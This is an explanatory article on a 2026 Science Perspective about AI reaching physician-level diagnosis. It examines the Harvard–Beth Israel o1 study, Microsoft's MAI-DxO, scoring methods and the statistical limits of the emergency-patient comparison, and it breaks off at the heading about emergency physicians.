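# The 2026 Science Perspective on AI and physician-level diagnosis

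## What is the article, and what does it argue?

"AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?" is a commentary on artificial intelligence in medical diagnosis by Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia. *Science* published it on 30 April 2026 as a Perspective, a short article in which researchers discuss the meaning of new work in their field. It is two pages long and presents no new data. It discusses a study in the same issue by Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues, many of them at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study compared doctors with AI models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hopkins and Cornelisse accept that such models can match doctors at diagnosis from written information, but argue that this does not make them ready for use with patients.

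Hopkins, the senior author, is an associate professor and leads a cancer epidemiology laboratory at Flinders. Cornelisse is a PhD candidate there and studies whether generative AI tools are safe and accurate in healthcare. Neither took part in the study, and The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare* reports that they wrote the Perspective by invitation. Much of the coverage came in May, when Flinders University published its own account, *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks*. The description below is based on the two authors' public statements and on named reports that quote or summarise the Perspective.

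### The study under discussion

Attempts to diagnose by computer are almost as old as computers. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed, also in *Science*, testing such systems on difficult medical cases, and developers have used such cases ever since. The usual task is to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the example of a fever, which may come from seasonal flu or from life-threatening sepsis. A useful list has to include the dangerous possibility as well as the common one.

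The systems in the Harvard–Beth Israel study are large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full version that December. Brodeur's team used the preview for published cases and the full version for emergency patients, a distinction that several news reports omitted.

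Five of the six experiments used written cases prepared for publication, teaching or earlier research, and covered diagnosis, choosing treatments and further tests, and estimating probabilities. The sixth used the hospital records of 76 patients who had come to the emergency department at Beth Israel, and did not affect their care. The model and two attending physicians (fully trained doctors with final responsibility for patients) each gave a differential diagnosis at several stages of the visit, starting with triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency. At triage, the model's answer was exactly or nearly right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the two doctors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*.

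In an early version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) described the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. They noted that decisions in an emergency department often depend more on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient next than on naming the disease, and that they had tested the model without a doctor working beside it. The Perspective is not a rebuttal, because Hopkins and Cornelisse agree with them on most of what remains unknown and use their two pages to discuss what hospitals, developers and regulators should do about these unknowns.

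### The argument

The argument starts by conceding that AI systems have shown they can work through clinical problems about as well as doctors. Hopkins said in a statement released by Flinders University that they had done so "notably on the same scenarios used to train clinicians themselves." In the Perspective, the two authors treat this as a change in how researchers should test medical AI. They write that the study "sets a new evaluation benchmark", in a passage Lindell quotes in *Can AI Outperform Human Doctors?* From now on, they argue, researchers should compare AI with physicians on authentic clinical tasks, and ideally also include physicians working alongside the AI. Brodeur and colleagues observed that most earlier studies of LLMs in diagnosis and treatment had no human comparison at all, and a score of 80 percent on hard cases means little until someone has measured how doctors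 do on the same ones.

The Perspective then argues that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor" and that physician-level performance on authentic clinical tasks is a fundamentally harder challenge. A critical letter about the study, published online by *Science*, quotes the sentence about examinations as a caution. allenlimd reproduces the letter in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. The sentence can also be read as partly crediting the study, since the emergency experiment used unedited hospital records and so came closer to authentic work than any examination does.

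The AI received only text. According to Flinders University, the Perspective argues that medical practice also involves examining the patient's body, listening, understanding the patient's medical and social circumstances, and taking responsibility for what happens, and that current AI systems cannot safely do these things on their own. Developers are working on the technical gaps in sight and hearing. Aged Care Insite's *Researchers urge caution as diagnostic AI outpaces regulation* reports the Perspective's point that newer models such as GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro take in images, audio and video, and that rigorous evaluation has to keep pace. The argument about responsibility does not weaken as models improve, because even a model with perfect eyesight would leave open who answers for a missed heart attack.

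Hopkins and Cornelisse argue that accuracy on a defined task is only one part of readiness. Clinical AI must also deliver "equitable, cost-effective, and safe outcomes", as quoted in The Medical Republic, supported by accountability, transparency and continuing monitoring. A system can fail any of these requirements while its average accuracy stays high. It can be inequitable, for example, if it is right for most patients but wrong far more often for a particular group. Hopkins and Cornelisse cite an earlier healthcare algorithm that worsened racial disparities. One expert whose comments the Science Media Centre collected raised the same concern about the study itself, saying that nobody knows whether the model's errors fall mainly on elderly patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms.

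Systems can also fail when people use them outside the task on which researchers tested them. The authors write that high accuracy on a validated task does not guarantee that a system in actual use "will confine itself to that task." Their example is ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI did not design for triage. When researchers presented it with emergencies, it triaged them anyway and rated more than half as less urgent than they were. This problem applies more to general-purpose LLMs than to older medical software, because a program that reads only heart tracings cannot give advice about a rash, whereas a chatbot will usually answer whatever the user types.

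The authors expect this problem to grow. In another passage that Lindell quotes, they write that AI models are changing from "static question-and-answer tools into agents", meaning systems that take a series of actions toward a goal. Such an agent might analyse a patient's records, listen to a consultation and use other predictive software. The Harvard–Beth Israel study gave the model a fixed body of text and scored the answer, so it did not test this kind of system.

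### With a doctor or without one

The Perspective is more open on who should be in charge than most of the coverage suggested. "The prevailing proposal for AI in health care is not replacement but collaboration", it says in a sentence quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Just Beat Doctors at Diagnosing ER Patients. Don't Get All Excited*. Under that proposal, clinicians supply oversight, knowledge of context and accountability. Clinical decision support software already works in a similar way, informing a clinician who still makes the decision. Adam Rodman, a Beth Israel physician and senior author of the study, drew the same comparison at a press briefing and noted that doctors who use such software remain personally answerable for their choices.

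But the authors do not assume that the partnership works. They write, "That collaborative configuration itself must be tested", and add that some have argued that AI may do certain well-defined tasks better independently. Lindell takes this to mean that Hopkins and Cornelisse believe AI may perform better on its own, but their sentence covers only well-defined tasks and begins "It has been argued", which reports a position without adopting it. The authors themselves call for testing whether a doctor's involvement makes the AI safer, as it is supposed to.

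### What should come first

The authors answer the question in their title with a set of conditions for wider use. Developers should define the system's task, including what it is not for. Independent evaluators should compare it with human clinicians on that task, openly enough that others can hold the developer to account. According to Aged Care Insite's account of the argument, nobody can tell whether a system helps patients or endangers them without a defined task and a human comparison. Clinicians need support in using the system, and monitoring has to continue after it enters service. Success should be judged throughout by whether patients do better.

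In their study, Brodeur and colleagues similarly called for monitoring of AI decision support as it spreads and for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time a tool comes into use instead of reusing old records. They weighed the risks of AI against the harm that diagnostic errors, delays and lack of access to doctors already cause, and suggested that wider use of these tools might reduce that harm. Hopkins and Cornelisse grant that AI could help doctors in busy, high-pressure settings, but they put somewhat more weight on the harm that a poorly tested system could add.

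People disagree about what doctors should do in the meantime. According to Semafor, the head of one medical AI company thinks it borders on malpractice for a doctor not to ask a leading model for a second opinion already. The study does not support so strong a view, because it did not measure whether a second opinion from the model changed a doctor's decision or a patient's recovery. It also does not show that such use does harm. Hopkins and Cornelisse note that many doctors already use AI at work, sometimes without their institution's oversight, so they do not propose withholding it until the evidence is in. They say AI is being deployed faster than it is being evaluated, and they ask for what Hopkins calls "deliberate and controlled integration", which is compatible with carefully supervised use while trials go on.

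### "Can reason" and the caution that follows

The title seems to promise a more enthusiastic article than this one. It opens by stating flatly that AI can reason like a physician, while The Medical Republic and Flinders University both put the warning in their headlines. The claim and the warning are consistent if "reason" has the narrow sense that the authors give it elsewhere. In the university's account, Cornelisse speaks of "seemingly human-like clinical reasoning on text-based tasks". The claim is about the model's performance on written cases, for which it produces a list of diagnoses or a plan that physicians score as highly as a colleague's. "Seemingly" leaves open whether the model reaches its answers in a way that resembles a doctor's thinking. Physicians also do much more than reason about written cases, which is the starting point for the second half of the title.

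Brodeur's team changed their own title in a similar way. The early version from 2024 had "superhuman performance" in its title, while the version in *Science* is called *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The new title names the tasks without making a claim about the mind or the profession, and is arguably the more exact description of what both articles discuss.

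Cornelisse made a bolder claim to The Medical Republic, saying that AI now matches experienced doctors at reasoning through "real messy emergency department cases". This is a fair description of the experiment, but the evidence for it as a general claim is a text-based comparison with two doctors on 76 patients from one hospital.

### Statements outside the article

The Perspective is short and its authors spoke about it at some length, so reports have tended to mix its text with their comments. The best-known lines come from the university's press release. Among them, Cornelisse says that "we do not allow doctors to practise without supervision and evaluation" and that AI should meet comparable standards, and Hopkins says that patients deserve technology that improves care in the real world. These are the authors' views, but they should not be cited as the text of the Perspective.

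Cornelisse gave the most practical list of requests in his interview with The Medical Republic. He wanted researchers to evaluate AI in supervised settings that resemble real care, using visual and audio data as well as text. He wanted studies that compare AI working alone, clinicians working without it and clinicians working with it. He also asked for clear definitions of what each tool is and is not designed to do, transparent human benchmarks for the quality of its answers, and evidence on whether the tools improve patients' outcomes. Most of this restates the Perspective in plainer terms. The three-way comparison is the most useful elaboration because it turns the general remark about testing collaboration into a study that a hospital could run. With only two of the three groups, researchers could not tell whether the doctor was improving the AI's work or the AI was improving the doctor's.

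Other points in the interview reflect Cornelisse's Australian audience. He said that most large models are trained on US data, so their outputs may not suit Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients or people from other cultural and linguistic backgrounds, and that a health service should look at good local data on a tool's performance before adopting it. He wanted defined responsibilities for the clinician, the hospital and the software developer. He also said that AI is "probably safer" under a trained clinician who can recognise a wrong answer, which favours human oversight more than the Perspective's sentence about tasks that AI might do better independently. He suggested that anyone deciding whether to rely on medical AI ask whether they trust the system that deploys and evaluates it.

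The forecast that AI agents will be commonplace in emergency medicine within ten years is often repeated alongside the Perspective, but it comes from a separate *Science* news story, not from the article or the interviews. Semafor credits the forecast to the journal's reporting.

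## How well did the models diagnose published cases?

The Perspective opens by conceding that AI can work through clinical problems about as well as doctors. The evidence for this comes largely from written cases. The best known are from clinicopathological conferences, where a physician reasons aloud through a puzzling case before a pathologist gives the answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes them regularly. In the Harvard–Beth Israel study, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3 percent of 143 such cases. The same experiment also produced figures of 52, 88.6 and 97.9 percent. All four are correct, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse when quoted without definitions.

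### Why journal cases became the standard

Following Ledley and Lusted's 1959 proposal requires hard cases with definite answers. The NEJM cases meet both requirements. The hospital has already settled the diagnosis, often with a biopsy or a specific laboratory test, so a grader can compare a program's answer with it. New cases also appear throughout the year, giving developers fresh material.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, describe the series of published cases as a benchmark for every generation of diagnostic software. Some early programs calculated the probability of each disease from the patient's findings. Others applied rules written by experts, and later symptom checkers interpreted descriptions in ordinary language. Because developers tested all of these on cases from the same series, researchers can track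 progress over decades, but only roughly, since the cases differed between programs.

### How two physicians marked the answers

Brodeur's team used all 143 cases from 2021 to September 2024 that had a section headed "Differential Diagnosis". The model produced a differential diagnosis for each case. Two attending physicians in internal medicine, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, both of whom co-wrote the study, independently rated each differential.

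Kanjee and Rodman used the Bond score, named after the lead author of a 2012 evaluation of diagnostic software. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact final diagnosis and 4 if it contains something very close. A score of 3 means that a suggestion was related closely enough to have been helpful, and 2 means that it was related but unlikely to help. A list with nothing close scores 0, and the scale has no 1. The two gave the same score in 120 of the 143 cases and settled the rest, about one in six, by discussion. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement.

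A list of diagnoses earns its Bond score for containing the correct one, wherever it ranks. In one example from the 2024 version by Brodeur and colleagues, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. The model ranked anthrax of the skin first, tularaemia second and *Erysipelothrix* third, and its list scored 5. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had mostly suggested more common skin infections for the same patient and scored 3. The newer model clearly did better, but a doctor who read only its first suggestion would still have investigated the wrong disease.

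The Bond score also depends on a single entry in the list, so a list can score well for naming the right disease and still omit a dangerous alternative that the doctor ought to exclude. This may help explain an apparently contrary result from April 2026. In a study summarised in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that LLMs were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at producing a differential. Rao's team scored the differential separately, as one of five areas of clinical reasoning.

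### One model, four accuracies

The four figures for o1-preview differ in how generous the marking was and, in one case, in which patients the researchers counted.

| Figure | Cases | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 143 | The first diagnosis on the list is correct |
| 78.3% | 143 | The correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list |
| 88.6% | 70 | An exact or very close diagnosis is anywhere on the list (Bond score 4 or 5) |
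| 97.9% | 143 | The list contains at least a potentially helpful diagnosis |

The most useful figure depends on how the model would be used. For a second opinion, 78.3 percent (112 cases) is a reasonable choice, because a doctor can read a list and recognise a possibility they had not considered. For a system that had to act on its own answer, 52 percent would be more suitable. The 97.9 percent figure (140 cases) is the weakest claim of the four, because it includes wrong suggestions that might have pointed a doctor in a useful direction.

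The 88.6 percent figure comes from a comparison of o1-preview with an older model, GPT-4. Kanjee and Rodman had taken part in an earlier study of GPT-4 on 70 cases from 2021 and 2022, which are also among the 143. On those 70, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 62 cases (88.6 percent) and GPT-4 in 51 (72.9 percent). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time (P = 0.015). In a case-by-case comparison, the models tied on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 did better on five, so the newer model was better overall, though not on every case. The 88.6 percent is not an improvement on the 78.3 percent, because it also counts very close diagnoses and covers about half as many patients.

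None of the four compares the model with doctors. That comparison uses 101 of the cases, for which an earlier study had collected physicians' answers. According to Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview beat those physicians on its first diagnosis and on its first ten. Among the journal cases, only these 101 support the statement that the model outperformed doctors.

### Choosing the next test

The researchers then asked the model, in the same conversation, which diagnostic tests it would order next to narrow its list of possible diagnoses. They left out seven cases in which the question made no sense and compared the model's plan with the hospital's in the other 136. The model chose the correct test in 87.5 percent of these cases. Its plan would have been helpful in another 11 percent and unhelpful in 1.5 percent, or two cases.

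The raters agreed on 87 percent of the plans that both had scored, but kappa for this marking, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every plan gets top marks, because two raters would then agree most of the time even if neither read carefully. The low value is still a reason to trust the exact percentages less, particularly the split between "correct" and "helpful".

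The plans were also long. For a patient whose kidneys were losing phosphate because of a hormone-producing tumour, the model proposed the blood test and specialised scan that the hospital had used, and got full marks. It also proposed a test for coeliac disease, a whole-body MRI scan and several genetic panels. In another case, the model listed 20 investigations, including a bone marrow biopsy and screening for heavy metals, but omitted the decisive one, a blood ammonia test, and scored 0. Plans earned marks for containing the right test and, judging by the first example, lost none for extra tests, which on a ward cost money, take time and are sometimes painful.

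### Had the model already seen the answers?

OpenAI trained o1-preview on text published up to October 2023, and most of the 143 cases were in print by then. The journal keeps them behind a paywall, but they may have entered the training data anyway. A model trained on a case and its solution could repeat the diagnosis without working it out.

To check for this, Brodeur's team compared cases from before the cutoff with later ones. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8 percent of the earlier cases and 73.5 percent of the later ones. The researchers report no evidence of a significant difference (P = 0.59).

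The percentages imply that the model solved 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones. These counts match the overall total of 112 of 143, and a standard chi-squared test on them, with the usual correction for small numbers, gives the published P value. With only 34 later cases, each one is worth about three percentage points. Solving two more would have nearly closed the gap, and solving two fewer would have roughly doubled it to 12 points. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 10 points after the cutoff to a drop of about 23. The difference was not significant, but the test was too small to distinguish between no memorisation and a moderate amount.

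Memorisation may have raised the 78.3 percent somewhat, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it. The model's training text predates the later cases, yet the model still listed the right diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of them. Even the lower end of the uncertainty range, about 56 percent, would be a respectable result on cases this difficult. The study also tested the model on six older cases that researchers have never released publicly, so that nobody can train on them. The model's median score on those was 97 percent. Six cases are very few, and the markers used a different scale, but the result gives no sign that the model does much worse on unfamiliar cases.

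### From reading a case to working one up

All these results come from 2023 and 2024 models. By the time *Science* published the study in April 2026, OpenAI had released o3 and then GPT-5, and Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well. The traditional task leaves little room to show improvement when a model already lists something helpful in 98 percent of cases.

It also omits much of the work of diagnosis, because the model receives the whole case at once, after doctors have asked the questions, ordered the tests and written down what mattered. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). King's team has built a test in which the model has to ask for the information, and a system to take that test,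 the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, and *Science* published the finished study on 22 October 2026. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of both the 2025 paper and the Harvard–Beth Israel study.

The test uses 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. For example, one opening gives the age of a woman who came to hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils, and mentions that antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The person or program making the diagnosis can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

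A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. At first it replied "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that the hospital had never done, but that suggested that the diagnosis they were considering was wrong, so the researchers changed it to supply realistic invented results that fit the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

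Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 using a rubric written by physicians. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be expected to stay largely the same. In the 2025 version, the scoring model was o3, which MAI-DxO also used for its main results, so the scoring could have favoured the system. Physicians who re-scored 112 answers disagreed with o3 on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

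MAI-DxO itself is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors on a panel:

- **Dr Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests per round that would best separate those diagnoses.
- **Dr Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
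- **Dr Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information.
- **Dr Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After this internal debate, the panel gives its diagnosis if it is certain enough. Otherwise it asks a question or orders tests, and the next round begins with whatever information the Gatekeeper releases.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that had begun to fall out. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. Under MAI-DxO, the panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed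 scurvy. A nerve disorder would explain the weak legs but not the bleeding gums, and Dr Challenger's role on the panel is to find such mismatches.

### What the 83 percent compares

MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in about 83 percent of the 304 cases, against about 36 percent for doctors. Its task was considerably harder than the one on which o1-preview scored 78.3 percent, because it had to commit to a single answer using information it had requested itself. The closest comparison is o1-preview's 52 percent for its first diagnosis, although human markers judged those answers and counted only exact matches.

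The doctors' conditions changed between the two versions of the study. In 2025 the researchers recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four as hospital generalists. They typed questions to the same Gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. The researchers barred them from search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because a search could have turned up the published case with its answer. The doctors averaged 20 percent, and the best of them reached 41 percent. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the headline figures for the AI covered all 304. Using all 304 did not inflate the AI's score, because it tended to do better on the 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so they are stronger evidence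 against memorisation than the 34 cases in the Harvard–Beth Israel study.

Doctors normally look things up, so a ban on doing so is a serious handicap. Lapid reports that the generalists in the *Science* version could use textbooks and the internet. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives their score as 36 percent. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, puts the doctors' results between 22 and 36 percent, and the lower figure probably belongs to doctors without such help. Reports that still describe the system as four times as accurate as doctors are using the 2025 comparison. When doctors can use reference materials, the system is a little over twice as accurate.

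Even the 36 percent figure is a poor measure of how often doctors are right in practice. The doctors worked alone, on cases that editors had chosen for their difficulty and teaching value, and many of the cases were outside their specialties. In practice, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist instead of finishing the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. No one has yet reported a comparison between MAI-DxO and a team. The 47-point gap is good evidence that the system can draw on more medical knowledge than a lone generalist can look up in a short session, but the gap would probably be smaller against a team.

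### How much the panel of five adds

The 2025 version also gives results for the same models without the panel, and adds the estimated cost of each work-up. The researchers counted each visit as $300 and took test prices from a large American health system.

| Who made the diagnosis (2025 version) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without reference materials (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
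| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, as Yesil also concludes. Switching from GPT-4o to o3 raised accuracy by 29 points, while adding a single panel to o3 raised it by about three, which was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and o3's accuracy rose significantly only when several panels were combined.

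The panel's clearer benefit was lower cost. On its own, o3 ordered tests freely, much as o1-preview had done on paper, and its work-ups cost more than twice as much as the doctors'. The panel cut that cost by 40 percent without losing accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 proposed a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The dollar figures are rough and leave out the discomfort, risk and delay of testing, but the researchers applied the same prices to doctors and models.

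None of the benchmark's 304 patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. A system could score very well while suggesting rare diseases far too often, which in an ordinary clinic would send many people for unnecessary tests. The *Science* version adds cases of somewhat more typical patients from a database of emergency admissions, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Those tests were also simulations, but Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel, will test how well the system can triage people in the emergency department's waiting room.

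## What did the comparison on emergency patients show?

In the last of its six experiments, Brodeur's team switched from published cases to the records of the 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel. At every stage of the visit, OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis more often than either of two doctors. At triage it did so for nine more patients than the better doctor, and at admission for two more.

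This experiment avoids two problems with the journal cases. Nobody had edited the records into a teaching case, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained its model on a hospital's private files. The doctors also assessed the same patients as the model for this study, whereas in the other five experiments the doctors' scores came from earlier research, as the critical letter that allenlimd reproduces points out. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Rodman had expected "a fun experiment" that "wouldn't work that well".

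Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* and Angelo are among the reports that call the model in this experiment o1-preview instead of o1.

### What the model and the doctors had to read

The early version of the study describes the method more fully. In it, Brodeur and colleagues explain that they picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period, all of them admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The team could not retrieve one patient's data, so the early version covers 79 patients. The published version covers 76, and the different totals are why some reports give o1's accuracy at triage as 65.8 percent and others as 67.1 percent. In both versions, o1 leads the better doctor by nine patients.

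The researchers took text from three points in each patient's stay:

- **Triage.** The first text gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, first vital signs and means of arrival, along with the triage nurse's note, urgency rating and presumptive diagnosis.
- **Emergency physician.** The second text came from the end of the emergency visit. It held the physician's history, examination and reasoning, with laboratory results and imaging reports.
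- **Admission.** The third came from the ward or intensive care unit and included the admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

Two attending physicians in internal medicine and two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, each produced a differential diagnosis from every text. Only the first five diagnoses on each list counted.

The researchers had not edited the text, but clinicians had already done much of the diagnostic work recorded in it. An admitting team's assessment normally names the disease the team suspects, and even the triage text contained a nurse's first guess. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, makes this one of three objections to the coverage. Panthagani points out that the model did not interview or examine anyone, choose the tests or decide which patient to see first.

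Rodman largely agrees with this objection. In an interview with Narang (2026), published in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman said that LLMs are very good at combining information a physician has gathered, and can collect it from a patient in conversation, but are poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient and calling other people. The comparison was still fair in this respect, because the two doctors worked from the same text and could not see the patients either. But the objection does count against descriptions such as Harvard Magazine's, which says the model conducted "real world triage" in a live setting, when the model only read records and returned lists.

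### How the raters judged the lists

Kanjee and Rodman, who had marked the journal cases, also marked these. Each of them first read every patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis, and they settled their differences in person. They then gave every list a Bond score without knowing who had produced it. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

LLMs and doctors format differential diagnoses differently, so the researchers had to disguise the lists to hide their source. They used software to extract the disease names and a separate language model to spell out abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". An emergency physician on the team then compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found that the process had garbled one.

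Kanjee and Rodman also guessed whether each list came from a person or a machine. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6 percent of the lists and named the source correctly for 15.2 percent. That leaves only about 1 percent for wrong guesses, so this rater's guesses were right more than nine times in ten, and something about roughly one list in six revealed its source. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4 percent and was correct for 3.1 percent, so that rater's few guesses were right only slightly more often than wrong. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful. It was for most lists, which left only a little room for bias.

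The two raters gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54 percent, with a kappa of 0.51), and they had agreed far more often on the journal cases. Real patients are probably harder to score because they often have several problems at once and may leave hospital without a biopsy or other test that confirms the diagnosis. Disagreements between a 4 and a 5 would not have affected the results, since both count as successes, but a disagreement between a 3 and a 4 determines whether a list succeeds. Because the raters seldom knew the source of a list, such disagreements should have added more noise than bias to the comparison. Even so, a lead of nine patients is small when two experienced physicians at first disagreed on the scores for nearly half the lists.

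### The results at each stage

The table gives the share and number of the 76 patients for whom each list contained an exact or very close diagnosis.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The diagnosis could appear anywhere in the list of five, so the letter that allenlimd reproduces is wrong to say that o1 put it "at the top" for 67.1 percent of patients. The letter's complaint that the Bond score favours long lists is more reasonable. This is less of a problem here than in the journal cases, where the model could list any number of diseases, but a doctor who listed only two possibilities still had fewer chances to be right than a model that listed five.

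The humans and both models improved as the records grew, and o1 did better overall than GPT-4o. In the early version of the paper, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that both models consistently outperformed the humans. In *Science*, they make that claim only for o1, and only at "multiple touchpoints".

They also write that the gap was widest at triage, and much of the coverage repeats this, but it is true only for Doctor 1. Doctor 1 trailed o1 by nine patients at triage, eight at the next stage and two at admission, while Doctor 2 trailed by 13, 15 and nine. Averaged over the two doctors, o1's lead was slightly larger at the second stage than at triage. The differences between the first two stages are too small to mean much, so it is safer to say that o1 had a similar lead at both and a smaller one at admission.

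The letter's author takes the shrinking lead as a sign that the model's advantage depends on information being scarce. The numbers fit that explanation, since between the second and third stages each doctor diagnosed 13 more patients correctly, while o1 diagnosed seven more. But o1 also had fewer missed diagnoses left to correct, and the third-stage text included the admitting doctors' opinion, which may have brought everyone's answers closer together.

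### What 76 patients can settle

At triage, o1 led Doctor 1 by nine patients out of 76, or about 12 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 77 percent for o1 and from about 44 to 66 percent for Doctor 1. The overlap does not mean that the lead was due to chance, because the model and the doctor assessed the same patients. The relevant comparison is between the number of patients on whom only o1 succeeded and the number on whom only Doctor 1 did.

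The totals in the table put o1 nine patients ahead of Doctor 1, but they don't show whether that lead is statistically significant, because they are consistent with different splits of the patients on whom only one of the two was right. If o1 was right about 13 patients whom Doctor 1 got wrong, and Doctor 1 was right about four whom o1 got wrong, a lead at least that large would arise by chance 4.9 percent of the time in a simple paired test, just inside the usual 5 percent limit. If the split was 14 to five, the probability rises to 6.4 percent and the result is no longer significant.

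Brodeur's team used a more elaborate method, a regression that can allow for some patients being harder to diagnose than others. They found significant differences at triage and at the emergency physician's stage, but not at admission. They do not specify in their text whether the differences were significant against both doctors or only against Doctor 2, whom o1 beat by a wider margin. The evidence that o1 did better than these two doctors early in the visit is reasonably good, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

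A larger sample would make real differences easier to detect. If a model and a doctor disagree about three patients in ten, a simple paired comparison needs about 165 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 12-point gap. With 76 patients, the chance is a little under half. Detecting a gap as small as the one at admission would take thousands of patients.

The experiment was also too small to show whether the model and the better doctor were equally good at the admission stage. A lead of two patients in 76 fits a real advantage of ten percentage points for the model, but it also fits a modest advantage for the doctor. The result therefore doesn't support Panthagani's statement that there was "no difference" at that stage, or the claim in the letter to *Science* that the two were equivalent.

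The comparison also included only two doctors, a limitation that more patients would not fix. At the second stage, o1 beat Doctor 1 by eight patients, and Doctor 1 beat Doctor 2 by seven. At admission, Doctor 1 was much closer to the model than to the other doctor. If two attending physicians from the same specialty can differ this much, a third might well have matched o1 or fallen far behind. Nearly all of the hundreds of physicians cited in the study's summary were used for comparison in the experiments on written cases.

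### Would emergency physicians have done better?

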